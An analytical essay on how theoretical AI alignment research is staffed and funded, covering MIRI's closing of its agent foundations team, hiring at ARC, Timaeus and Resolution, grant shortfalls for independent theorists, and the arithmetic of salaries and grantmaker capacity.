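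A month later MIRI closed the Visible Thoughts Project, which it had announced in November 2021. The project was meant to build a new kind of data set for training models to show more of their inner workings. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) again referred to the leaders' pessimism about solving alignment.

In June, MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, no longer expected this type of work to yield significant results soon enough. Senior staff had considered giving the team a new focus, or letting it operate as an independent group with its own restricted funds under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided that a separation made more sense. They also praised the team's work as "stellar".

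MIRI's decision to let its theorists go is some evidence against the view that only a shortage of people holds theory back. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million each year from 2019 to 2024, and it had a team of experienced theorists whom it had struggled to recruit. It let them go because its leaders thought the money and attention would do more good elsewhere. They might have been wrong. But if they were right, another theorist would have added little at MIRI in 2024, however hard theorists were to find.

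### A former recruiter's account

Some years after the hiring push, a former MIRI employee who had joined in 2016 wrote an account of it. The writer was one of three people with some responsibility for recruitment. Another was Buck Shlegeris, a researcher who also led the hiring of engineers. The account is from memory and the writer no longer spoke for MIRI, but it's the most detailed explanation anyone has given.

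The former recruiter thought MIRI's recruiting was half-hearted mainly because its management was weak. MIRI couldn't direct people closely, so it looked for those who would work out for themselves what was useful. Someone who came for a salary of $1 million might instead work on making MIRI better at extracting money from its funders. The recruiter could imagine an organisation that was very good at using people who work mainly for pay, but said MIRI was not one.

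MIRI also tried to hire someone to master the machine learning literature for the institute. That knowledge would qualify the person for very well-paid jobs elsewhere, so interviewers had to judge both whether candidates could learn the material and whether they would leave once they had. MIRI gave several people a trial and hired none.

The former recruiter also admitted that nobody on the staff was a great recruiter. Shlegeris came closest, but he was also good at research and spent less time recruiting than a full-time recruiter would have. Slow replies may have lost some candidates, and an unknown number of promising emails may have gone unread. The former recruiter once happened to notice one among the undecided applications and referred the sender to another institute, which hired her.

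The former recruiter's account also mentions money, though in third place. In 2016 MIRI asked recruits how much they needed for money not to be an issue, then decided whether to pay it. The former recruiter gave two figures, one that would leave a little to save each month and another, three times as high, that matched their previous income as a data scientist. MIRI preferred the lower one. By about 2018 it was paying engineers something like $100,000 to $200,000, which the former recruiter put at roughly 60% of what Facebook would have offered. In its 2017 appeal MIRI had said that it would generally pay excellent applicants whatever salary they needed to work there, which could be much less than they could earn elsewhere.

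The former recruiter guessed that MIRI spent about one year of Shlegeris's time on recruiting and got about one year of equivalent work back from the people it hired. Eight new researchers would together have done far more than a year of work, so the guess presumably counts only people who would not have come anyway, or values a year of Shlegeris's own research well above a year of a typical recruit's. By this estimate, recruiting gained MIRI about as much staff time as it used, before counting salaries or any benefit to other organisations. Even in retrospect, the former recruiter was not sure that Shlegeris should have spent more time on it.

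### How it looked to applicants

Outsiders saw less of these difficulties and were harsher. In the 2022 discussion *Have You Tried Hiring People?*, one commenter asked why MIRI didn't have recruiters searching LinkedIn every day, as Facebook and Amazon do. The commenter had found two vacancies on MIRI's website and a statement that the institute was hiring less than in recent years. The advertisement for research fellows included a recommended path to the job, which seemed to the commenter to mean doing a lot of MIRI-style work for free before MIRI would consider an applicant.

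Part of this criticism is unfair to the earlier period. By 2022 MIRI had abandoned its main programme and was looking for a new plan, so it had little reason to hire many engineers. The complaint about the path to a fellowship is more serious, because MIRI chose its theorists in much the same way in 2018, when it had money and wanted to grow. Unpaid preparation suits students and people with savings, but it is a lot to ask of a mathematician with a permanent post, who would have to neglect their own field for work their department might not value.

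An applicant for an engineering post gives a more personal account in *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next*. The applicant, who lived abroad and hoped to become a researcher eventually, applied in February 2020 and took a multiple-choice test a few days later. MIRI promised to get in touch once the pandemic no longer prevented it from hiring, but never did. By the end of that year MIRI no longer had the programme the engineers were meant to support, so the job may have disappeared, though MIRI could still have told the applicant.

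One forgotten candidate is weak evidence about a whole institute, but the story fits the former recruiter's description of an overstretched staff. It also bears on Kokotajlo's remark that nobody was turning up at MIRI with new proofs and asking for a job. An employer that answers slowly or not at all will hear from fewer people over time, and its staff may then conclude that few people are interested.

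### Why the record settles less than it seems to

The hiring numbers show that steady funding helped MIRI grow. It added three research staff in 2018, when it was paying for internships, workshops and better salaries, and five more in 2019. The delay roughly fits the 2015 recruiter's argument that such activities had to run for a year before they produced recruits. Without a comparison, it's impossible to say how many would have come anyway. MIRI had brought in five researchers in the year or so before autumn 2016, with less than a third of its 2019 budget.

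Those five are a reminder that the later hiring push did not test the supply of theorists. MIRI wanted engineers because it thought they would be easier to find, and it mostly hired engineers. The distinction between engineers and theorists was not always clear. One of the first engineers it hired in 2017 had spent four years at Google and had a doctorate in mathematics, with a thesis on the theory behind a kind of quantum computer. But MIRI did not use its new money to find out how many more people it could recruit for agent foundations at $200,000 or $400,000 a year. Its slow hiring for agent foundations could mean that very few people were good enough, or that it was looking in very few places.

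The failure of the research is also weak evidence about the supply of able people. If the theory behind the programme was wrong, as Soares thought possible, better recruits would at best have discovered this sooner. If he and his colleagues managed the work badly, a larger team could have made things worse. MIRI described its management structure as "pretty flat" and said that individual taste tended to dictate its more mathematical research. Open Philanthropy's advisors had already remarked on how much supervision would have helped, and the former recruiter gave weak management as the main reason for not hiring more. These people observed MIRI at different times and from different positions, so their agreement is some evidence that management was weak.

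Someone who believes that few people can do alignment research could argue that this shortage also explains the weak management, because anyone able to direct the research is also able to do it, and Shlegeris could not recruit and do research at the same time. That may be true, but it implies that an extra $1 million would have been better spent on freeing such people from other duties than on more recruits. MIRI did hire more operations staff in 2018, but there is no sign that it hired an experienced research manager.

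Outsiders can't settle this by reading the work, because MIRI kept most of it private. A funder can normally judge whether the twentieth researcher produced as much as the tenth. Even MIRI's friends couldn't do that, and its largest donor relied on a committee vote instead. The published work of the agent foundations team, the part of MIRI that grew most slowly, is easier to assess. One current employee, speaking personally, calls the team a "slam dunk" whose ideas became foundational to later discussions of agency.

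In 2017, MIRI said that with ten times as much money it would offer candidates trial periods at competitive pay and look for them in many more places. Its spending grew about three and a half times between 2017 and 2020. It used some of these methods to recruit engineers, but never tried them on a similar scale for theorists.

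## What do ARC and newer theory groups show about hiring?

MIRI chose its theorists mostly from people it already knew and spent its new money on engineers, so it never tested whether open recruiting and high pay would bring in more theorists. ARC came closer to testing this. It advertised publicly for theorists, offered up to $400,000 a year, and by 2023 was telling mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists that they didn't need to have worked on alignment. Nearly five years after its first job notice, it had five full-time researchers.

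### From two researchers to five

The Alignment Research Center published its first hiring notice, *ARC is hiring*, in December 2021, when its only researchers were Christiano and Mark Xu. They wanted to hire one or two more in early 2022 and hoped to grow significantly over the next few years. They encouraged hesitant readers to apply, since they didn't mind reading a lot of applications.

By the summer of 2023 Jacob Hilton had become the third permanent member of ARC's theory team, which also had up to three temporary members at a time. ARC paused hiring in January 2024, expecting to reopen it in the second half of the year. It paused hiring again from April 2025 until about August, according to its *Researcher (expression of interest)*, which puts the permanent staff at four. In September 2026 ARC listed five full-time researchers: Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike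 Winer.

Three of those five were not permanent members in 2023, and Xu is no longer on the list. So over about three years ARC added three people who stayed, or about one a year. Others may have joined and left in between.

ARC didn't explain either pause in its notices or say how many people had applied. A lack of money could have been the reason. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Alignment Research Center* puts Open Philanthropy's support at just over $260,000 by July 2022, which is less than one year's salary at the top of ARC's range. But that figure covers only one funder and ARC's early period.

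Another possible reason is that ARC had too few people to supervise recruits. In the spring of 2024, a few months after the first pause began, Christiano, who had led a team of three, became head of AI safety at the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a post described in NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*. Whatever caused the pauses, a group that lacked only good applicants would have had little reason to stop looking for them, unless it had decided that reading applications wasn't worth the time.

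The pauses probably also reduced the number of applicants. If ARC kept to the dates it announced, it was closed to applicants for about ten of the twenty months between January 2024 and August 2025. People finishing a doctorate usually have to find their next job within a few months, so some must have found ARC closed and gone elsewhere.

### Ten weeks as a visitor

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offers visiting positions year-round as trials, typically for ten weeks, and says that most of its team members started that way. It also considers people directly for permanent posts, but the requirements are "significantly higher". In earlier notices, ARC said it expected to consider people directly only if they had a legible research record.

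Applicants on the theoretical side took a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles at home, then had a half-hour non-technical phone call and spent a day at the office. These steps can show whether someone thinks quickly and knows the basics, but they can't easily predict whether the person will do well on a problem that nobody has yet stated properly, which is what much of ARC's work involves. A CV doesn't show this either, especially when a young mathematician's papers answer questions that a doctoral supervisor chose. Ten weeks of working together gives ARC a much better idea and lets it try out someone it would not yet hire permanently.

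The trial is also cheap. ARC paid interns $15,000 a month in 2021, so a ten-week visit at that rate would cost about $35,000. In 2023 ARC expected to invite around half of its visitors to stay, and in a later notice it expected to invite between a third and a half. It would therefore spend $70,000–105,000 on visitors' pay for each person it invited, well under the lowest annual salary in its range.

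ARC's rate of a third to a half doesn't show that able people are common, because it covers only visitors who had already passed the other steps. In the earlier example, one applicant in a hundred was able, and two good reviewers left a shortlist of eight able people and ten others. A trial would then keep a little under half. We would therefore expect a rate like ARC's if ability was that rare and the screening was good, but also if ability was common and the screening was mediocre.

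ARC grew more slowly than the rate might suggest. If it had one or two visitors at any time, in the middle of the range it reported, and each stayed ten weeks, about eight people would visit in a year and ARC would invite three or four of them to stay. Yet it gained only about one lasting researcher a year. Either visits were rarer or longer than this, ARC kept fewer people than it expected to, or some of those it wanted turned it down or soon left. The last possibility would suggest a problem with pay or competition, whereas rare visits would suggest a lack of suitable applicants or of staff to look after them.

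Students, and professors with no teaching until autumn, can do the trial in Berkeley over a summer. Someone with an ordinary job would have to resign for at most an even chance of a permanent offer. ARC says it can be flexible about the length of a visit, and it can sponsor visas, but it prefers people who will work from its office.

### How many newcomers five researchers can supervise

ARC also takes newcomers through MATS, a fellowship that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with mentors. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* lists all five of ARC's full-time researchers as mentors, including Christiano. Fellows work at ARC's offices and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, though two or three hours is not uncommon. A typical fellow also spends about a quarter of their time working with others or learning about their research.

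If five fellows each met their mentor for one hour a week, the meetings would take up only 2.5% of the working time of ARC's five researchers. If each fellow spent ten hours a week, a quarter of their time, with ARC's staff, the five would use a quarter of the team's time, before counting mentor meetings. The actual share lies somewhere in between, because fellows also work with each other and some of their conversations with staff help the staff's own research. At the upper end, the five researchers couldn't take many more than five newcomers without giving up a lot of their own work.

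ARC asks these fellows for mathematical maturity and a background in mathematics, physics or computer science at the level of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university. It prefers but doesn't require the ability to do productive research without a formal problem statement, so it seems to think that some people can develop this ability after they arrive. Thousands of students a year probably meet the mathematical standard.

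However, ARC also wants fellows who might join it by September 2027, and its recent notice is for people who can start by the end of 2026. It is looking for people who are almost ready, and it isn't paying anyone to train for three or four years. That makes sense for a group that expects to know within a year or so whether its approach is failing, but it means we can learn little from ARC's experience about how many theorists a longer programme could produce.

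### Timaeus grew faster and paid less

Timaeus, announced in October 2023 (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, *Announcing Timaeus*), works mainly on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that connects the shape of a network's error landscape (how its errors change as the numbers inside it change) to what the network learns. By spring 2026 it had a team of about 20 and was advertising for three research scientists and one engineer at $80,000–200,000 a year. Both ends of that range were about half of what ARC offered.

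The comparison suggests that a theory group can grow without high salaries by hiring more kinds of people in more places, though it doesn't show that pay is unimportant. Many of the 20 were not theorists. Only one of the three kinds of scientist Timaeus was looking for would prove theorems, while the others would run experiments or improve sampling methods. Timaeus also let people work remotely or from Berkeley, Melbourne or London, so it could hire people who would never have moved to California. ARC is small partly because it chose to work mostly in one office on one difficult idea.

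Timaeus wanted its theorists to have a graduate degree in mathematics, mathematical physics or theoretical computer science, preferably a doctorate, but it didn't require detailed knowledge of singular learning theory. Its staff had come from fields such as algebraic geometry and statistical physics. It was also starting a fellowship for tenured academics who wanted to contribute without leaving their universities.

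The terms had been worse a few months earlier. In its January 2026 round, Timaeus offered contracts at $50–100 an hour, tied to grants of six months to a year. It hoped to keep successful contractors longer but couldn't promise to until it had confirmed more funding. Money was clearly limiting the group, even though it had some and was hiring. A postdoc with two years left on a university contract would take a real risk by leaving it for a six-month one, even at higher pay, so any employer who recruits on such terms will find fewer able people than exist.

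### What open posts at a small group can tell us

ARC often wants more researchers than it has. But its visiting positions are open all year, so it would still be advertising them even if excellent candidates applied every month. ARC has also kept its salary range at $150,000–400,000 in every notice from 2021 to the latest one that gives a figure, despite several years of inflation, so it hasn't tested whether higher pay would attract more people.

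ARC's record is some evidence that not many people meet its standard, know about the job, and would move to Berkeley for it. If dozens of them had applied each year, ARC could presumably have hired the best few directly and grown faster. But it may not have had enough money to pay them or enough advisors to guide them.

Figures for each stage of a hiring round would help most. Suppose 500 people apply and ten pass the test and the day at the office. If six of the ten then take jobs at AI companies, the group has a problem with pay, or perhaps with its location. If all ten would come but there are advisors for only three, the problem is supervision. An outsider would see the same small staff and the same open post in either case, or if only one of the 500 had passed. ARC could publish these figures without naming anyone, and they would be more useful to funders than more opinions about how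 rare talent is.

### A $160 million theory organisation

In June 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus started a non-profit called Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). It is now called Resolution. Its research directors will report to Geoffrey Irving, a co-founder and the institute's former chief scientist. He had announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving the institute for family reasons and moving back to the Bay Area.

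Resolution plans to reach 40 to 80 staff within two years and to pursue several theoretical approaches at once, alongside experiments. A handful of research directors will each control hiring in their own area. This may ease a problem in small groups, where a candidate has to impress one founder with one view of the subject. The founders noted that no large alignment organisation focused on theory, and hoped that filling this gap would attract strong theorists.

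Resolution reported in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it went from the first conversation to a confirmed grant in only six weeks. The grant is about eleven times the total of the same funder's four general grants to MIRI. Of the $160 million, $52 million depends on a combination of hiring success and computing needs, so Coefficient Giving evidently didn't assume the hiring would succeed.

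The remaining $108 million is a lot for a group of this size. If Resolution had 60 staff at a guessed cost of $400,000 each, it would spend $24 million a year on them, and the $108 million would last four and a half years. Resolution also intends to spend heavily on computing, so the money will run out sooner, but salaries are unlikely to limit it at first.

Resolution is paying well above what theory groups paid before. Its salaries in Berkeley start at $236,000 and rise through five levels to $930,000, according to a jobs board's copy of its *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*. Most strong researchers would join at one of the two lowest levels, the higher of which pays $346,000. Several people from Timaeus now lead Resolution, and even its lowest salary is more than the highest Timaeus advertised in the spring. Comparing applications before and after the pay increase would be a rare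 chance to see how theorists respond to pay, although Resolution's size and longer funding would also attract people.

### New theorists or new employers?

So far, Resolution has mostly gathered people who were already in the field. By August 2026 it had merged with Timaeus and was approaching 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. Timaeus had about 20 people in the spring, and at least three of Resolution's founders came from the UK institute. If everyone at Timaeus moved across, only about seven staff, including operations, came from elsewhere.

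Resolution's founders wrote that a shortage of experienced researchers to join founding teams was already one of the obstacles to spending money in the field, and that they might make it worse by recruiting the same people. For now, they don't plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, which they acknowledged could harm the next generation of researchers.

The field can lose something when people move between employers. The institute's alignment team had run the Alignment Project, a £30 million programme, and the people who left took their knowledge of it with them. ARC is even more vulnerable, because if two of its five researchers left for better-paid jobs elsewhere in Berkeley, it would also lose two-fifths of its mentors.

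But moving people can also make them more productive. A researcher on a six-month contract spends part of it looking for the next one. Another case is Resolution's new agent foundations team, which Jeremy Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. It consists of Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni, and will continue in the spirit of MIRI's old team, which Garrabrant led until it left MIRI in 2024. The new group will recruit more experienced researchers soon, and interns and junior researchers later.

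All five were already in the field, so this added no theorists, but it gave them colleagues, salaries and the prospect of taking on students, which independent researchers find hard to provide for themselves. MIRI's leaders had stopped expecting such work to produce significant results soon enough, and Gillen doesn't claim that money changes this. He thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and considers delaying superintelligence a higher priority.

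The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is the better example of people coming in from outside. RESI's *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence* lists three founders. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing why. Vinod Vaikuntanathan is also a leading cryptographer. Adam Tauman Kalai left OpenAI's safety systems team to start the institute, so he at least was already working on AI safety.

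The founders are cryptographers who want to change AI safety the way their field changed the design of secret codes. Cryptographers used to design a code, wait for someone to break it, and patch it. Later they learned to define security precisely and to build systems that meet the definition under stated mathematical assumptions. Finding the right definition is close to what agent foundations researchers call the hard part of their work, so cryptographers may be better prepared for it than most mathematicians.

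Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan came to alignment by helping to found an institute where they and their colleagues can choose the questions, rather than by answering an existing group's advertisement. If other eminent theorists also want to choose their own questions, groups that recruit for their own agendas will keep reporting that such people are unavailable. RESI plans to bring in more researchers through working groups and a visitor programme, but it hasn't announced who will lead the groups or exactly what they will study.

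## Do capable theorists go unfunded?

Resolution now employs Abram Demski on its new five-person agent foundations team, but two years ago he was asking readers to pay for his research. He was on the MIRI team that closed in June 2024, and is best known for *Embedded Agency*, an account of agent foundations that he wrote with Scott Garrabrant. His case counts against the view that theoretical alignment research is short only of people, because he was already one of the few people doing it when he was asking for money.

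### After MIRI

Demski studies when an agent that can modify itself will keep the properties that make it safe. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he wrote that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had no grant yet. MIRI's discussions about the team's future, and then the search for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly the same research, and he planned to.

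He opened an account on Patreon, where supporters pledge money monthly, hoping to avoid regularly justifying his work in grant applications. One reader replied that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level to earn a salary. At $50 a month, the highest level for a time, 200 supporters would bring in $120,000 a year before fees.

His colleagues had the same problem. A commenter on the newsletter in which MIRI (2024) announced the closure described weeks of work to find a charity that could receive donations for the team. The commenter at first thought MIRI was making a very bad mistake, but came to believe the theorists would do better with their own budget than inside an organisation that was not hopeful about their work. AFFINE (the Agent Foundations Field Network) then applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. It received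 only "relatively small amounts of funding", and one of its organisers thought the researchers would probably have to keep applying separately.

Demski's position improved in 2025. In his *Understanding Trust project update* (2026), he reported that grants and donations had covered his research for 2025 and 2026, and that he was raising money for 2027 on Manifund, a site where donors pick projects to support. He had also supervised four newcomers in the spring of 2025, two of whom became co-authors of one of his papers. The MATS page *Abram Demski* lists him as a research scientist at AFFINE and a mentor. He has since joined Resolution with Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, so Coefficient Giving, Resolution's only funder so far, now pays for research that MIRI's leaders had given up on.

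A well-known theorist therefore spent months looking for money, but he kept working in the meantime and eventually found it. He mostly lost time, which is still a serious loss in a field whose members expect to have only a few years. His case is also weak evidence about lesser-known theorists. Someone who gave up after three rejections and took a programming job would probably not have written a public update about it.

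### Small grants in 2025

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives a better idea of how much theorists could raise. Twelve evaluators estimated how much good each further dollar to each applicant would do, and the donor, Jaan Tallinn, decided how much weight to give each evaluator. They recommended $34.33 million in all. At least seven of the awards went to theorists or small theory groups.

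| Recipient | Amount recommended |
|---|---|
| Eisenstat's research programme | $593,000 |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 |
| David Lorell | $230,000 |
| James Payor | $202,000 |
| AFFINE, technical research | $165,000 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory | $140,000 |
| AFFINE, algorithm design | $79,000 |

Together these come to $1.67 million, about 5% of the total. Adding Timaeus and a smaller project called Live Theory would raise the share to 6%, although more than half of the money for each depends on other donors matching it. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, received more than all seven theory awards combined. AFFINE's two awards came to $244,000, about the lowest salary Resolution now pays a researcher in Berkeley.

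The list shows that some established theorists had funding. Eisenstat's award was large, and MIRI received half of it on behalf of his programme. A copy of MIRI's 2026 staff page on Longterm Wiki still lists him under research. Wentworth received $200,000 of his award before the evaluators finished. But the list contains only successful applications and leaves out how much each applicant asked for, so an award of $79,000 might be everything a project needed or a quarter of it.

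The breakdown by panel is also hard to interpret. The main panel of six, which included Nate Soares of MIRI, recommended nothing for AFFINE's work on algorithm design. A panel of three recommended $64,000, and the rest came from an average of all the evaluators' views. The six may have thought little of the project, or they may have expected others to pay for it. If they thought little of it, the project was funded only because the fund had appointed another panel.

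### When the money ran short in 2023

Two years earlier, Wentworth had argued in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023) that money had become the main limit. For years, grantmakers had told him that they could fund everyone they found promising and still have money left. The hard part was turning that money into new researchers. Within a month or two, this had reversed. His evidence was mostly word of mouth, but the Long-Term Future Fund, which was paying for his research, apparently could not afford all the grants it wanted to make. He did not know whether the shortage would last. Researchers might have entered the field faster than donors, who would then catch up.

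Most people who replied agreed, and one offered an explanation. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had been a generous funder of AI safety until it collapsed in November 2022. Its money, and the promise of more, had encouraged people to start projects, some good and some not. Then promised grants never arrived, and organisations that had been paid were afraid to spend the money in case they had to return it. In 2023, far more people applied to other funders than those funders could support.

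If this account is right, it is also evidence that money can enlarge the field. FTX's funding lasted about a year, and the number of applicants stayed high afterward. However, the commenter was describing AI safety in general and did not say how many of the newcomers were theorists or how good they were.

The sums involved were small. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* cites a fund manager's estimate, from September 2023, that the Long-Term Future Fund would be $450,000 a month short for the next six months, or $2.7 million in total. That is less than half of one per cent of the $700 million that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, planned to give away that year across all its causes.

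So money existed, but it did not reach the fund that most often paid individual researchers. The people who replied to Wentworth disagreed about why. One had asked Open Philanthropy staff at a conference, who said they had too few qualified grantmakers to hand out money faster. Another pointed out that Open Philanthropy had publicly raised its standard for grants because less money was available overall. Both could be true, since Open Philanthropy's investments might have fallen in value while its staff also struggled to review the grants it could still afford.

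Even people who wanted to help had difficulty finding out whether the field was short of money. *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency* describes about six months of trying to choose between doing alignment research and earning money to donate. None of the people consulted mentioned the shortage. Without that information, a capable researcher or a donor could have made the wrong choice.

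### Where the money goes in 2026

Funding prospects have changed greatly since the shortage of 2023. Coefficient Giving expects to direct roughly $1 billion to AI this year, and lukeprog reports that dozens of other philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions on AI safety and governance over the next several years. Resolution expects a large part of the new money to come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. Much of this money is still only hoped for, and the experience with FTX is a good reason not to start a long project that depends on it.

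Nobody publishes the share of philanthropic spending on AI safety that goes to theory. Resolution's $160 million grant is meant to last for several years. The whole grant equals 16% of Coefficient Giving's expected AI grants for this year, but if the guaranteed $108 million lasted four years, it would come to $27 million a year, or a little under 3%. Part of that will pay for experiments and computing. Theory therefore probably receives a few per cent of philanthropic spending on AI safety, though this estimate rests on one large grant and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list.

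The distribution has changed more than the share. Resolution's grant is nearly a hundred times the combined total of the seven awards of 2025. A theorist whose ideas appeal to one of its research directors can now expect a high salary and several years of security. One who prefers to work alone, or whose approach none of the directors likes, still depends on awards like those in the table above. Resolution intends to pass a small part of its grant on to outside researchers. Its founders also promised in *Sequent scale and automation* (2026) to speak up for smaller groups with funders, and admitted that one advantage of a large organisation was giving funders "a larger single target".

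### Why small theoretical proposals lose out

Coefficient Giving says it has unspent money because it has too few people to decide where it should go. lukeprog expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and possibly more than $100 million. The organisation routinely hires fewer people than it planned to. It has also moved towards designing projects itself and looking for people to found them, which takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications. It closed an open call for proposals to make room for this work. That is probably bad for independent theorists, who are more likely to propose their own idea than to fit a project a funder has designed.

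Grant size matters a great deal here. If each proposal took 100 hours to assess, as MIRI's agenda took Daniel Dewey in 2016, a grantmaker working 1,800 hours a year could assess 18 proposals.

According to a reply to Wentworth's post, the average AI safety grant in 2022 was $38,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund and $1.3 million at Open Philanthropy. Even if every proposal succeeded, the amount one person could hand out would depend heavily on grant size.

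| Size of each grant | One grantmaker's total per year | Grantmakers needed to hand out $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $38,000 | $0.7M | about 1,460 |
| $200,000 (one theorist for a year) | $3.6M | about 280 |
| $1.3M | $23.4M | about 43 |

In practice a grantmaker would spend an afternoon, not 100 hours, on a request for $38,000, ask a friend about the applicant, and decide. This may be reasonable for a training course that resembles others. It works badly for an unusual mathematical programme, because an afternoon is enough to notice that the idea is strange but not to find out whether it is good. The writer who published the 2022 figures thought it might be easier for a well-known organisation to get $1 million from Open Philanthropy than for an individual to get $10,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. Others answered that the real divide was between people the grantmakers knew and people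 they didn't. The two divides overlap, because people grantmakers know are also more likely to get the money to start an organisation.

The table also shows why critics think that hiring more grantmakers can't be the whole answer. If staff must assess every grant individually, spending ten times as much on grants of the same size takes ten times as many staff. Paying 280 grantmakers $250,000 each would cost $70 million, or 7% of the $1 billion they handed out. Finding 280 people with good judgment would be much harder than paying them, and finding 280 who could also follow a proof about self-modifying agents seems hopeless. The alternative is to use methods that need less judgment from the funder's own staff, such as matching other people's donations or giving theorists money to distribute. Both rely on other people's judgment, which can also be wrong.

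Marcus Abramovitch doubted that there was a general shortage of grantmakers. Replying to lukeprog, he estimated that about 1,400 people work full-time on AI safety and about 50 are full-time grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker. At ten people per organisation, each grantmaker would cover fewer than three organisations, and many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grants. He suspected that most grant renewals would be quick.

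A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that the right comparison was with the people who would be working on AI safety if somebody funded them. This is fair, since a count of people who already have funding leaves out those who failed to get it. The grantmaker also argued that renewals involve more than a yes or no, because staff advise grantees and help them hire. Abramovitch was not convinced, and said that if finding things to fund was the harder task, perhaps some grantmakers should leave and do the work themselves.

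His ratio makes it less plausible that the field as a whole is short of grantmakers, but there could still be almost none who can judge theory. If one in ten of Abramovitch's 50 could properly assess a proposal in agent foundations, there would be five such people in the world, and some of them would have a personal connection to most of the applicants.

One commenter suggested using outside experts part-time, as government research funders do. Open Philanthropy did this in 2016, but MIRI had doubted beforehand that such reviewers could judge its work. A funder would need some expertise of its own to decide whom to believe. Another commenter asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate less. Julian Hazell, one of its grantmakers, replied that funders in general were already investigating less than they had a year earlier.

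Less scrutiny would help Demski, whose work other theorists had vouched for, but it might do harm elsewhere. Wentworth has given the strongest warning about this, even though he thought the field was short of money. In the discussion of his 2023 post, he said he would rather have no funding than government funding. He expected officials not to understand the problem and to fund projects that were about alignment in name only. The people working on those projects, he thought, would soon make up most of the field and set its standards, and good researchers would then have trouble finding one another. He expected this to be especially bad in alignment, which has no equivalent of a clinical trial to show which ideas worked.

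His critics replied that universities support plenty of specialised work that politicians don't understand, and that decisions in AI safety were no better informed. One of them had talked to funders and concluded that they mostly relied on superficial signs of quality. Wentworth thought existing funders understood the problem at least well enough to take it seriously before it was fashionable. Noticing early that a problem matters, though, is easier than telling which of two mathematical approaches to it will work.

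### What a rejection tells the applicant

A rejected applicant can't easily tell which of these problems kept her from being funded. Suppose a fund has $5 million and 60 proposals, each asking for $125,000, and its staff fund the 40 they rank highest. A theorist ranked 45th is rejected. Another $1 million would have funded eight more proposals, including hers, so she lost out for lack of money. It is equally true that the staff found 44 better proposals.

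Now suppose the same fund has $10 million, enough for all 60 proposals. The staff still fund only 40, because they think keeping the remaining $5 million for next year would do more good than funding the other 20. The theorist receives the same letter, but a further donation to the fund would not have helped her. Finally, suppose the staff had time to read only 50 of the proposals, and hers was not among them. She might get the same letter, or hear nothing for months, because the fund had too few readers.

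Coefficient Giving resembles the fund with money left over. Besides the groups that fall below its required return or are waiting for a review, lukeprog mentioned some that want other donors and some whose needs have grown since their last grant. Only someone inside the organisation knows which of these describes a given group. An anonymous commenter complained that people in AI safety keep reading that the field lacks talent, apply, and then hear that there isn't enough funding to take them. The commenter meant jobs and fellowships across AI safety, but a theorist who applies for a grant has no more information than those applicants.

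MIRI's closure of its theory team is one of the few cases where the reason is public. MIRI had money and people who understood the subject, but its leaders had too little hope in the work to continue it. Demski's later search for grants is harder to classify because he reported the outcome but not the reasons, which he may not have known. Some funders may have shared MIRI's view, others may have run out of money, and others may never have found anyone to read his work.

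Funders face the same uncertainty. Larks, who also replied to lukeprog, suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund why it had not fully funded the groups that apply to both. The Fund's evaluators could then give freely to a group that was only waiting for a review, and look harder at one that Coefficient Giving had reviewed and judged weak. Applicants would benefit from the same information. A theorist who learned that nobody had read her proposal could find a mathematician to vouch for it and apply again. If she learned that two experts had read it and preferred other work, she would know that she had to answer their objections or find a funder who disagreed with them.

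## Can pay, prizes and grants draw in established mathematicians?

The theorists who applied for grants after MIRI closed its team had already decided to work on alignment. Most people with the necessary mathematical skill work on other problems, at universities or in finance. A funder can try to attract them with higher salaries, prizes for finished work, or grants for alignment research at their current universities.

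### What a pay rise costs

A theory group with eight researchers might pay each of them $400,000 a year, the top of ARC's range. If it doubled everyone's pay to $800,000, the number of suitable people it attracted would depend on the supply elasticity, which is the percentage rise in the number of available researchers for each 1% rise in pay.

If the elasticity is 0.5, the number of researchers grows with the square root of pay, so doubling pay multiplies it by about 1.41. The group grows from eight theorists to about 11.3, and its annual salary bill rises from $3.2 million to about $9.05 million. Each of the 3.3 added people therefore costs the group roughly $1.8 million a year. More than half of the extra $5.85 million, $3.2 million, goes to raises for the original eight.

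| Supply elasticity | Theorists after pay doubles | Extra cost per theorist added |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.5 | $2.9M |
| 0.5 | 11.3 | $1.8M |
| 1 | 16 | $1.2M |
| 2 | 32 | $0.9M |

If the group could pay the higher salary to newcomers only, each would cost $800,000 in every row of the table. With an elasticity of 0.5, the total extra cost would fall from $5.85 million to $2.65 million. But the original eight would soon learn that a new colleague earned twice as much, and some would ask for the same salary or leave.

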